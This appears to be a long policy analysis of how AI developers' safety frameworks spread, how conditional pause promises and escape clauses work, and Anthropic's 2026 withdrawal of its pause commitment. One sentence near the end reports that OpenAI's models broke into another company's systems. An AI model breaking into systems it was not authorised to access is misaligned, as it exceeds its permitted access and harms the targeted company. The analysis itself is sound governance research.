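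The laggard's choice depends on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe victory would be. If the leader pauses, the laggard will also pause once this ratio is above about 2.2. If the leader races, the threshold rises to 4.7, because the leader will probably win and create the danger however careful the laggard is. The leader's pause changes the laggard's decision if the laggard's ratio is between 2.2 and 4.7. Below 2.2, the laggard takes advantage of the pause by racing, which the paper calls "Subversion."

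Another argument is that the laggard should pause first. If it can't win, racing only puts pressure on the leader to cut corners. If the laggard stops and proves it, the leader has a chance to slow down safely. The laggard doesn't need to be confident that the leader will do so, because even a small chance is worth having if the laggard loses nothing by pausing.

The pause has no downside only if the laggard has no realistic chance of catching up, second place is worthless, and the laggard prefers a world its rival controls to one that nobody controls. The leader must also be able to see whether the laggard resumes, and be confident of staying ahead if it does.

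A laggard that could still win has to weigh the safety gained by pausing against the loss in its chance of winning. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the leader would respond by slowing down, and that this would cut the risk of catastrophe from 15 to 5 percent. The laggard's pause then lowers the risk by 2 percentage points on average. If catastrophe is five times as bad for the laggard as victory is good, both compared with losing the race without a catastrophe, the pause is worth it only if it lowers the laggard's chance of winning by less than 10 percentage points.

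In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, the follower should race because it can catch up, it earns more with every advance, and closing the gap brings the joint slowdown nearer. Most AI companies are closer to this position, since they have often matched a rival's model within months and can make money from second place. The case for pausing while behind better fits a state that is years behind and expects the winner to take everything. But such a state would have to trust the winner with its future, and the leader might keep racing even if it paused.

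## How safety frameworks spread among developers and into law

Safety frameworks, in which developers promise to stop at some future capability threshold, have spread further than any other form of voluntary restraint in AI. This may be because rivals that would not match a pause can still copy a promise that does not slow them down yet. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, and lawmakers in Brussels, California and New York had begun to require them.

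Political scientists call this kind of spread policy diffusion, meaning that one actor's adoption of a policy changes the chance that others adopt it. They have studied for decades why governments copy each other, and some of their methods are also useful for studying AI companies.

### Four ways for a policy to spread

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) distinguishes four ways a policy spreads. An actor may learn that the policy worked elsewhere. It may respond to competition, because its rivals' choices change how much it would lose by adopting the policy. It may imitate a leader it wants to resemble. Or a more powerful body may coerce it into adopting the policy.

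Learning and imitation are easy to confuse, but learning depends on what happened after someone else acted, while imitation depends on who acted. Shipan and Volden compare learning to keeping your hand off a hot burner after watching someone else touch it, and imitation to jumping off the garage roof because your older brother did.

Each mechanism leads to different expectations about who adopts a policy, when, and how closely they copy it.

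| Mechanism | Who adopts | When | How closely they copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Actors with the staff to study results | After there are results to study, and for years afterwards | They keep what worked and change the rest |
| Competition | Actors that could lose business to rivals | Once their rivals have adopted it, if it is costly | They avoid terms stricter than their rivals' |
| Imitation | Smaller actors that look up to a leader | Soon after the leader, or not at all | Closely, including names and format |
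| Coercion | Everyone the powerful body can reach | Around its deadline | As far as the rule demands |

### Telling them apart: smoking laws in 675 cities

Shipan and Volden tested the four mechanisms on the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They recorded when each city first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to cigarettes. For each year, they estimated the odds that a city still without one of these laws would adopt it.

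The study measured learning by the share of the state's population already living under the same restriction. It measured competition by the number of people in nearby cities without the law, relative to the city's own population, because smokers could take their business there. It measured imitation by whether the nearest bigger city in the state had the law. Coercion came from the state government, which could pass its own law or forbid cities to pass theirs, so coercion discouraged adoption in this study.

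The researchers also controlled for each city's wealth, education and form of government. They gave every year its own baseline, so that a nationwide burst of concern about smoking would not look like influence between cities. The table gives the estimated changes in a city's odds of adopting a law.

| What changes in the city's surroundings | Mechanism measured alone | All four measured together | Together, using the situation two years earlier |
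|---|---|---|---|
| Another 10 percent of the state's people live under the same restriction (learning) | +49% | +38% | +28% |
| Neighbors without the law grow by nine times the city's population (competition) | −33% | −26% | −21% |
| The nearest bigger city has the law (imitation) | about +200% | +58% | +28% |
| The state has a similar law (coercion) | −26% | −29% | −34% |
| The state forbids local laws (coercion) | −94% | −94% | −94% |

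All four mechanisms had an effect, but the estimated effect of imitation was much smaller when Shipan and Volden measured the mechanisms together. Much of what had looked like copying a bigger neighbor was a response to laws across the state. The effect of imitation also faded fastest. When they used conditions from two years earlier, their estimate for imitation fell by almost half, while those for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter.

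The effects also varied with city size. A city of 50,000 had 59 percent higher odds of adopting a law if its nearest bigger neighbor had one, compared with 34 percent for a city of 500,000. Competition stopped having an effect once a city reached about 147,000 people. Learning was stronger in large cities, which have bigger and more professional governments.

These measures are indirect. The share of people living under a law shows that a city had an opportunity to learn, but not that anyone there studied the results. A campaign that persuaded several cities in one state at once would also look like learning. Shipan and Volden could defend using indirect measures because health research had found that the laws worked, and because cities rarely repealed them.

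Nobody can repeat this analysis for AI, because there are only twelve frameworks to study, compared with roughly 500 adoptions by cities. Companies also keep rewriting their frameworks, whereas a city adopts its first smoking law only once. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps an index called *Published company policies* that lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. But one can still check which mechanism's predictions fit the record.

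Companies also differ from cities in having customers abroad. In *Racing to the Bottom?* (2006), Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski studied how ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for managing a company's effect on the environment, spread across 108 countries over seven years. They found that companies adopted it more in countries whose main export markets had already adopted it widely. Competition for customers can therefore spread a strict standard as well as a lax one. But outside auditors certify companies under ISO 14001, so buyers can ask for the certificate, whereas AI safety frameworks have no equivalent certification.

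Adopting a standard may also change little. In the 1990s the American chemical industry ran a program called Responsible Care, which at first had no outside certification and no real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that its members reduced their pollution no faster than other chemical companies, and possibly more slowly.

### From one company's policy to a legal duty

| Date | What happened |
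|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, and days later sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish frameworks |
| February 2025 | The Seoul deadline arrived, and at least six companies published frameworks or drafts |
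| July 2025 | The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| September 2025 | California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signed the RAISE Act |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the two companies that Anthropic says it encouraged, published their frameworks three and eight months after Anthropic's. OpenAI had announced that it was working on such a policy in October 2023, only five weeks after Anthropic's appeared, which is about as fast as one would expect if it was imitating Anthropic.

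But the British government was preparing the first international AI safety summit that autumn, and it had asked the leading developers to set out their safety policies. Google DeepMind's framework likewise appeared just before the Seoul summit. The idea also came from outside all three companies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which credits METR with introducing it in 2023. METR has an interest in claiming credit, but if it is right, Anthropic was the first to adopt someone else's proposal, and other developers might have adopted it without Anthropic's example.

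The Seoul promise explains the later adoptions better than influence between companies does. Sixteen companies promised in May 2024 to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more joined later. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published that February, although xAI's was a draft. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies announced over half of the frameworks in 2025. Companies that were learning from or imitating Anthropic would have had no particular reason to publish in the same month.

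This was mild coercion at most. No law punished a company for breaking the promise, and eight of the twenty signatories had not published a full framework by December 2025. However, all twelve companies with frameworks had signed. The summit may have pushed reluctant companies into publishing, or it may have attracted those already willing.

Anthropic could still have influenced these companies through governments. The Seoul promise had the same basic design as Anthropic's policy, with thresholds, tests and a commitment to stop if safeguards proved inadequate. Governments turned this design into a shared promise with a deadline, which probably did more to spread it than Anthropic's example alone.

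The promise worked less well in China. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists three Chinese companies, 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI, among the signatories that had not published a framework by late 2025. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the promise nor published a framework. Nationality may not be the main reason, since France's Mistral AI and the American company Inflection AI had not kept the promise either.

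In December 2024, seventeen Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of safety commitments that covered testing and transparency. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains its own models, published a risk framework with the consultancy Concordia AI. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. The idea of a capability threshold had evidently reached China, even though the Chinese companies that promised frameworks in Seoul had not delivered them.

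Lawmakers then took up the idea. In an earlier study of smoking laws, *Bottom-Up Federalism*, Shipan and Volden (2006) asked whether local laws build momentum for a state law, like a snowball, or reduce demand for one, like a pressure valve. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Health policy diffusion both horizontal and vertical*, local policies rose to the state level where legislatures were professional and health advocates were strong.

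Voluntary AI frameworks could have encouraged legislation, or discouraged it by convincing legislators that companies were already dealing with the problem. In California and New York, which have two of the country's most professional legislatures, they seem to have encouraged it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework that describes, among other things, how they set thresholds and test for them. This is so close to what the companies were already doing that it is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Legislators could also answer the objection that a framework was impractical by pointing to companies that had one. Congress has not passed a comparable law, and Anthropic complains that safety has gained little traction at the federal level.

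The California and European versions differ on the most demanding element, a duty to stop when risks are unacceptable. California's SB 53 requires a developer to review its risk assessments when it decides whether to release a model, and allows fines of up to $1 million if the developer violates its own framework. It does not say when the developer must stop. Signatories to the European code promise to proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable, though they judge for themselves what is acceptable.

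The law also reached at least one company that the Seoul promise had not. In 2025, Mistral signed the European code, which commits companies whose models pose systemic risks to give regulators a safety framework. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the underlying law.

### What the later frameworks copied

The nonprofits METR and SaferAI each compared the twelve frameworks in late 2025. METR checked which elements each framework contained. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Vague or optional commitments scored lower.

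| Element | Frameworks that contain it, according to METR | How firm it is, according to Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 | No framework scores above 40% |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Eight score 10% or less on thresholds expressed in numbers |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Four score 50% on a clear policy to halt, and the rest score 25% or less |
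| Some form of accountability | 12 | Seven score zero on internal audits, and none promises to let outside evaluators report without interference |

METR's count is generous. It includes NVIDIA among the companies with conditions for halting development because of a sentence about "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", though NVIDIA does not say what would make a pause necessary. Stelling and colleagues are much stricter. Anthropic had the highest overall score in their study, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. They chose a demanding benchmark, so the scores are better evidence of what is missing from the frameworks than of how a company behaves. They disclose that SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

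The companies copied the format much more faithfully than the obligations. Most published some tests and thresholds, but far fewer firmly committed to stopping, although all the Seoul signatories had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system in some circumstances. Anthropic promised a yearly outside review, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, was the only one to score 90 percent on outside audits.

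Competition would produce this pattern. A developer can publish a document and run tests at little cost, but if it had a firm duty to stop, it could lose the market to rivals that kept going. Small cities hesitated to restrict smoking for a similar reason when their neighbors still allowed it. Technical uncertainty could also explain part of the pattern, because a developer can't specify safeguards that nobody has invented. But it doesn't explain why audits and risk committees are scarce, since banks and nuclear plants have had them for decades.

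Companies show little sign of having systematically learned from each other's best ideas. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework combining the highest-scoring provision on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Companies outside the five leading developers had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. This may show that good ideas can come from any company, and also that a company gives up little by making a strict promise when its models are far from any threshold.

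Some companies later weakened their frameworks. xAI's February 2025 draft committed it to outside testing of its safeguards, but the August version dropped that commitment and some specific capability thresholds. By then xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as roughly doubling the pace of AI progress, but the next version of its framework replaced this with a "substantially" faster pace. Both companies made these changes before Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February 2026, so neither was following Anthropic's example.

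The wording of the frameworks is better evidence of copying than their dates, but it does not always suggest that Anthropic was the source. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, set a threshold for models that could help someone who had taken an introductory biology course create a biological threat. Anthropic's original policy did not define the person's background, but its 2024 revision described people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. G42 wrote of someone with "only introductory biology experience", which is closer to OpenAI's wording than to Anthropic's.

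Judging by their labels, later adopters also seem to have read several frameworks and borrowed from whichever suited them. Microsoft rates risks as low, medium, high or critical, as OpenAI first did. Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" resemble Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". Anthropic may have borrowed from OpenAI too. Some of the similarity may come from advisers such as METR, which publishes example drafts and offers to help companies write their own.

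### After Anthropic raised its safeguards

Until 2025, companies could copy a framework but learn little about how one worked in practice, because no developer had yet applied the stricter safeguards it had promised for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic did so on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic added filters that monitor requests and answers for help with such weapons, and more than 100 security controls.

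Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards without having determined that the model needed them. Its policy required them unless it could show that a model was well below the threshold, and allowed it to apply them early as a precaution. The activation should therefore have changed a rival's estimate of the danger only slightly. Suppose a rival thought there was a 20 percent chance that the model was dangerous enough to need ASL-3. If Anthropic would activate the safeguards 90 percent of the time when the model was that dangerous and 60 percent of the time when it was not, the activation should raise the rival's estimate only to about 27 percent.

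OpenAI took a similar step eight weeks later. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), dated July 17, describes an AI agent that could browse the web and run code. OpenAI treated the agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which activated stronger safeguards under its framework. Fortune (2025) noted that it was the first OpenAI product with this classification. OpenAI also called its decision a precaution, since it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It said the same of a version of GPT-5 in August.

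Other developers made less definite announcements. Google reported that month that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached an early-warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out further tests showing that the models had crossed a threshold.

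Similar progress at the two companies could explain most of this. In February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic expected to need stronger protections at about the same time. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had started preparing them although its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them. OpenAI probably also needed more than eight weeks to build and test its safeguards.

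The short gap alone proves little. If two developers were each certain to reach the same level at a random time within the same half-year, without influencing each other, they would reach it within eight weeks of each other 52 percent of the time. Over a full year, the figure would be 28 percent.

Anthropic may still have influenced OpenAI. ChatGPT agent scored about as well on OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities as o3, an earlier model from the same family that OpenAI had released in April without classifying it as High. So between April and July, OpenAI's willingness to apply the classification seems to have changed more than its models' measured abilities did. Anthropic's decision in May may have made it easier to act without proof. But the agent also had more tools than o3, and OpenAI may simply have waited until its safeguards were ready.

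Rivals may have learned more from ASL-3 about how practical safeguards are than about danger. Anthropic reported that its filters needed only moderately more computing power, and it released the model on schedule with them in place. As in Brandt's pollution model, others could see that the step was practical. Anthropic says that some other companies have since adopted similar filters for biological weapons. This would be learning in Shipan and Volden's sense if the companies acted because they saw the safeguards working, but they could instead have developed the filters to meet the thresholds in their own frameworks.

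The classification has since become routine. In August 2026 OpenAI treated its updated GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity. When a developer gives successive leading models the same label, the label no longer helps outsiders tell which model is more dangerous, but it still determines which safeguards the developer applies.

### Anthropic's verdict on its own influence

In February 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of what its policy had achieved. The company judged that it had largely succeeded in starting a "race to the top", its name for competition that pushes developers toward stronger safety practices. It had also hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments that the danger was real, so that they would act together, but it judged that this had mostly not happened.

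Anthropic benefits from being seen as the company that others followed. Admitting failure was also convenient, because the same announcement replaced several of its commitments and Anthropic had to explain why the old approach no longer worked. Neither the claim that others followed nor the admission of failure should count for much without other evidence.

There is some evidence that Anthropic influenced other companies' adoption of safety frameworks. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund write that eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic and that many modeled theirs on its policy. The frameworks' shared format supports the claim about modeling. But Williams and Freund do not try to separate Anthropic's influence from that of METR, the summits or OpenAI's framework. Without Anthropic, the Seoul promise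 would probably still have produced some frameworks, perhaps later and with a different design.

Whether there was a race to the top depends on the measure. More companies publish thresholds and test for them than in 2023. But two leading developers loosened parts of their frameworks in 2025, and xAI released Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had promised in its framework to share. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research showing that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights.

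There is stronger evidence that thresholds created little agreement about risk, because Anthropic's rivals described the same difficulty. OpenAI and Anthropic both raised their safeguards while saying they did not know whether their models had crossed the thresholds. Anthropic observed that its uncertainty was a weak basis for asking others to act. A competitor or government could reasonably reply that there was no reason to hurry if the developer with the best access to the model was unsure.

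Part of the problem was that most of the frameworks define their thresholds with terms like "meaningful" help for an attacker, without specifying how much help that is. Two companies can therefore test equally capable models and disagree about whether either has crossed a threshold. Clearer thresholds would make such announcements easier to compare, although Anthropic's experience with slow and ambiguous laboratory trials suggests that a numerical threshold would not be enough.

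The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had reached a high threshold because, as Williams and Freund point out, the declaration would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. A rival that knew this should have taken any such declaration seriously, but should also have been less reassured when Anthropic made none.

Anthropic's new policy may make the company's influence easier to test. The policy introduced regular Risk Reports, which describe the overall danger from Anthropic's models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. Williams and Freund hope other companies will copy both. Companies that publish something like the Risk Reports may do so because laws in California and the European Union already require similar information. A roadmap goes well beyond what those laws require, so a rival that soon published one in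 the same format would probably have got the idea from Anthropic.

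## Promises that depend on rivals, and promises withdrawn

In the February 2026 revision that introduced its Risk Reports, Anthropic also removed its promise to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. It replaced that promise with narrower ones, the strongest of which apply only if it has a clear lead or its competitors are being careful too. Such a conditional promise commits the company to less, but it could influence rivals more, because whether it applies depends on their conduct.

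A developer can promise restraint whatever its rivals do, or it can make a conditional commitment. One kind of conditional commitment has an escape clause, which lets the developer relax its promise if rivals fail to hold back. Another is a matching promise, which applies only once rivals hold back. The two have the same effect when everyone's conduct is visible, but they differ when a developer cannot tell what its rivals are doing.

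| Promise | Rivals are holding back | Rivals are not holding back | The developer cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Must hold back | Must hold back | Must hold back |
| With an escape clause | Must hold back | May go ahead | Must hold back |
| Matching | Must hold back | May go ahead | May go ahead |

Suppose a developer can establish 20 percent of the time that its rivals are holding back, can establish 20 percent of the time that they are not, and can't tell the rest of the time. A promise with an escape clause would bind it 80 percent of the time, while a promise to match its rivals would bind it only 20 percent.

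### The clauses developers have published

OpenAI added an escape clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards." It would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain "more protective," presumably than the rival's. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the clause does not rule out adjustments that increase the risk of smaller harms.

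Critics including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, objected to the clause (Fortune, 2025). In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by August the company was preparing another version.

The argument for making a promise depend on rivals is that no AI company can slow down by itself without regulators. Semafor reported that Google DeepMind's chief executive and Amodei had both suggested this.

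Anthropic's own clauses are in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2. They cover three situations:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
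- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then match or exceed their overall safety, and delay if it has to.
- One competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic will then make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

None of these promises covers well what may be the most likely situation, in which a single careless rival is a few months behind Anthropic. Rivals have usually been about that close. Anthropic would then have no secure lead, and its competitors would not all be careful, so nothing in the appendix would require a delay. The policy does add that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

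The matching promise could also help developers keep a high standard once they had reached it, but it wouldn't require any of them to improve first. If three developers with weak safeguards all adopted it, each could wait for strong evidence that the other two had already improved.

These clauses may soon apply. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which can mean that AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had reported, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The promise about a lead covers models that Anthropic will "imminently develop," so it could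 apply before a qualifying model exists, but only if Anthropic also had clear evidence that its competitors were not close.

### Three developers with the same escape clause

Suppose three developers each keep a costly safeguard, such as strict filters on questions about biology, and each is free to drop it once another has. If one drops its filters, the other two will soon follow because they all compete for the same customers.

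A mistake has the same result. Suppose the first developer wrongly concludes that the second has dropped its filters, and drops its own. The second and third see this real lapse and drop theirs in response. When the first developer looks again, the second has no filters, which seems to confirm the original conclusion.

Even a low error rate can undo the arrangement when nobody cheats. Every three months, each developer judges from outside whether its two rivals still have their filters, which makes six judgments in all. If each judgment has a 2 percent chance of being a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.98^6$, or about 11 percent. Over two years, the chance of a collapse is 62 percent.

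Suppose each developer also has a 1 percent chance every three months of actually dropping its filters, for reasons of its own. An outside evaluator with access to all three could help. Under a new rule, no developer may relax its filters until the evaluator confirms a lapse, and the evaluator wrongly confirms one false alarm in twenty.

| Arrangement | Chance that all three still have their filters after two years |
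|---|---|
| Escape clauses, with each developer judging from outside | 30% |
| Escape clauses, with an evaluator who must confirm any lapse | 75% |
| The same, but a developer that lapses first gets time to restore its filters, and half do | 85% |
| Unconditional promises, with no time to restore | 79% |

Verification removes most of the damage from mistakes, but it can't stop a real lapse from spreading. It may even help the lapse spread, because doubt no longer holds back the other two developers. With unconditional promises, a developer would at least lapse alone. This is why the time it takes to restore the filters matters, and an escape clause could easily specify it.

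OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay more protective might also stop the slide, if developers measured safeguards the same way. If all three developers start at 10 on a scale and one falls to 6, the others could go down to 7 but no further. But if each overrates its own safeguards by two points, a developer that means to stay one point above its rival would end up one point below it, at 5. The rival could then go down to 4, believing it was one point above, and so on. An evaluator who scored all three on one scale would prevent this.

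Real evaluators face harder questions than whether a filter is running. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold for automated research. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as the baseline, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it.

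METR also could not publish everything it saw. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models, among other things, and said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. A rival may therefore have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing the evidence that would matter most to it.

### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

Until February 24, 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a promise not to train or release models that could cause catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels." The phrase comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The new version left it out. Williams and Freund list several other changes:

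| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for future models | Required safeguards for two capability levels ahead | Plans for the next level only |
| Security against theft by states | A commitment at higher capability levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Models that could automate a junior researcher's work | An "affirmative case" that Anthropic had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No such requirement |
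| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |

Anthropic's rules also allow it to go ahead when it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, by arguing that other developers' models would pose much of that risk anyway. It must then compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must approve it.

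Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It also doubted that it could meet the highest standards alone, citing a RAND report that described the strongest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not have helped anyone.

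But Anthropic also concedes in its policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen." The company withdrew its promise because it expected rivals to behave badly, before it had seen them do so. In the three-developer example, this is equivalent to one developer relaxing a safeguard because it predicted that a rival would lapse, a prediction no evaluator could have confirmed.

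### Whether the old promise was unconditional

Critics say that Anthropic broke its word, and they have good evidence of how it presented the promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects much of it. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had once told a skeptic that the conditions under which Anthropic "commits to pausing" were very clear, and scolded him or her for not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. Critics also argue that this impression helped the company recruit people who worried about safety and answer its doubters.

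Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded much of this. He wrote that the early text and many of his colleagues' statements had made the promises sound far more binding than they turned out to be, and that this reflected poor judgment, including his own.

Anthropic's defenders can point out that its policy always allowed for exceptions. The first version had a narrow one for an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless developer on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, had a much broader one, under which Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

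The policy also said that Anthropic could revise it, and the company announced the change openly and did not weaken any safeguard already in place. Hubinger maintains that he said only that the policy drew clear lines, not that those lines would never change. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, had for years described the promise as less than binding, as even Habryka acknowledges.

The text supports the defenders' point that the old promise was conditional, so Anthropic never owed anyone a pause in every circumstance. But it also supports the critics, because the escape clause applied only if a rival had passed a threshold or was dangerously close to one. Anthropic has not said that any rival met that condition, and Mowshowitz points out that the company may now be the first to cross a threshold. The escape clause therefore cannot justify the withdrawal, and Anthropic has to rely on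 its general right to amend the policy. If a company can amend a promise at any time, only the embarrassment of amending it holds the company to its word.

The two sides disagree less about what Anthropic should do now. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but also that people should hold the company accountable for having promised so much.

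### What rivals could learn from the withdrawal

Suppose a rival thought there was a 50 percent chance that Anthropic would honor a costly promise. The rival assumes that a developer that meant its promises would withdraw one like this 30 percent of the time, because it had drafted the promise badly. It assumes a less sincere developer would do so 90 percent of the time. The withdrawal should then lower the rival's estimate from 50 to 25 percent.

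The open announcement should restore some of that trust. If a sincere developer would announce a withdrawal this openly 80 percent of the time, and an insincere one 40 percent of the time, the rival's estimate that the developer is sincere should rise to 40 percent. Williams and Freund prefer an honest retreat to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept, but they note that some people now trust the company's other commitments less.

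The loss of trust should be greatest for promises that require a sacrifice later. In the terms of the signaling models, Anthropic had tied its hands, but it turned out that it could accept the penalty for breaking the promise. Mowshowitz puts more hope in a developer that takes a stand today than in one that says it will take a stand later. He also promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever made a significant sacrifice by pausing for a long time.

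Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, nine months after it dropped its promise to pause. Rivals therefore could not safely infer from the withdrawal that Anthropic would never hold back. On the same day, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This promise doesn't depend on rivals, but it depends entirely on what Anthropic believes, so no outsider could show that the company had broken it.

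Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. The timing of OpenAI's decision in August to rewrite its framework fits that worry, but OpenAI had a more obvious reason, since its models had just broken into another company's systems. It also hardly needed an excuse, because its framework had already contained an escape clause for ten months when Anthropic made its revision. An OpenAI rewrite that dropped a duty to stop and cited competitors as the reason would be better evidence of Anthropic's influence.

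Anthropic may have had more influence on OpenAI earlier, when Anthropic broadened its escape clause. OpenAI announced a similar clause six months later, and both companies promised to say publicly if they used theirs. But they could have taken the idea from the same outside advisers.

The withdrawal drew wide criticism. According to Mowshowitz, almost all mainstream coverage described Anthropic as abandoning or walking back its core safety promises. Tegmark mocked the company for having asked people to trust that it would keep them. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he could recall only one case in which an AI company had kept a promise of burdensome safety measures when the time came to carry it out. He had never believed in Anthropic's policy, so its withdrawal gave him little reason to change his mind, and an equally cynical rival would have learned just as little from it.

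In his November essay, Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy in general terms. He admits "many mistakes" but argues that the record supports the strategy and that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Criticism of this kind could discourage other developers from making promises at all. One reader of Mowshowitz's post complained that people were punishing Anthropic more for breaking its safety promises than they punished OpenAI for not taking safety seriously. If rivals agree, they may conclude that vague promises are the safest to make.

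### Agreeing to pause, and the law against it

If developers will hold back only when others do, they could try to agree on a pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner." A public request was not enough in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called on all developers to pause their training runs for six months. Its letter attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused.

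Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which evaluators test each leading model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it. The other developers, once notified, pause work on similar models while researchers investigate the danger and reduce it. Everyone resumes work once the models meet safety thresholds agreed in advance.

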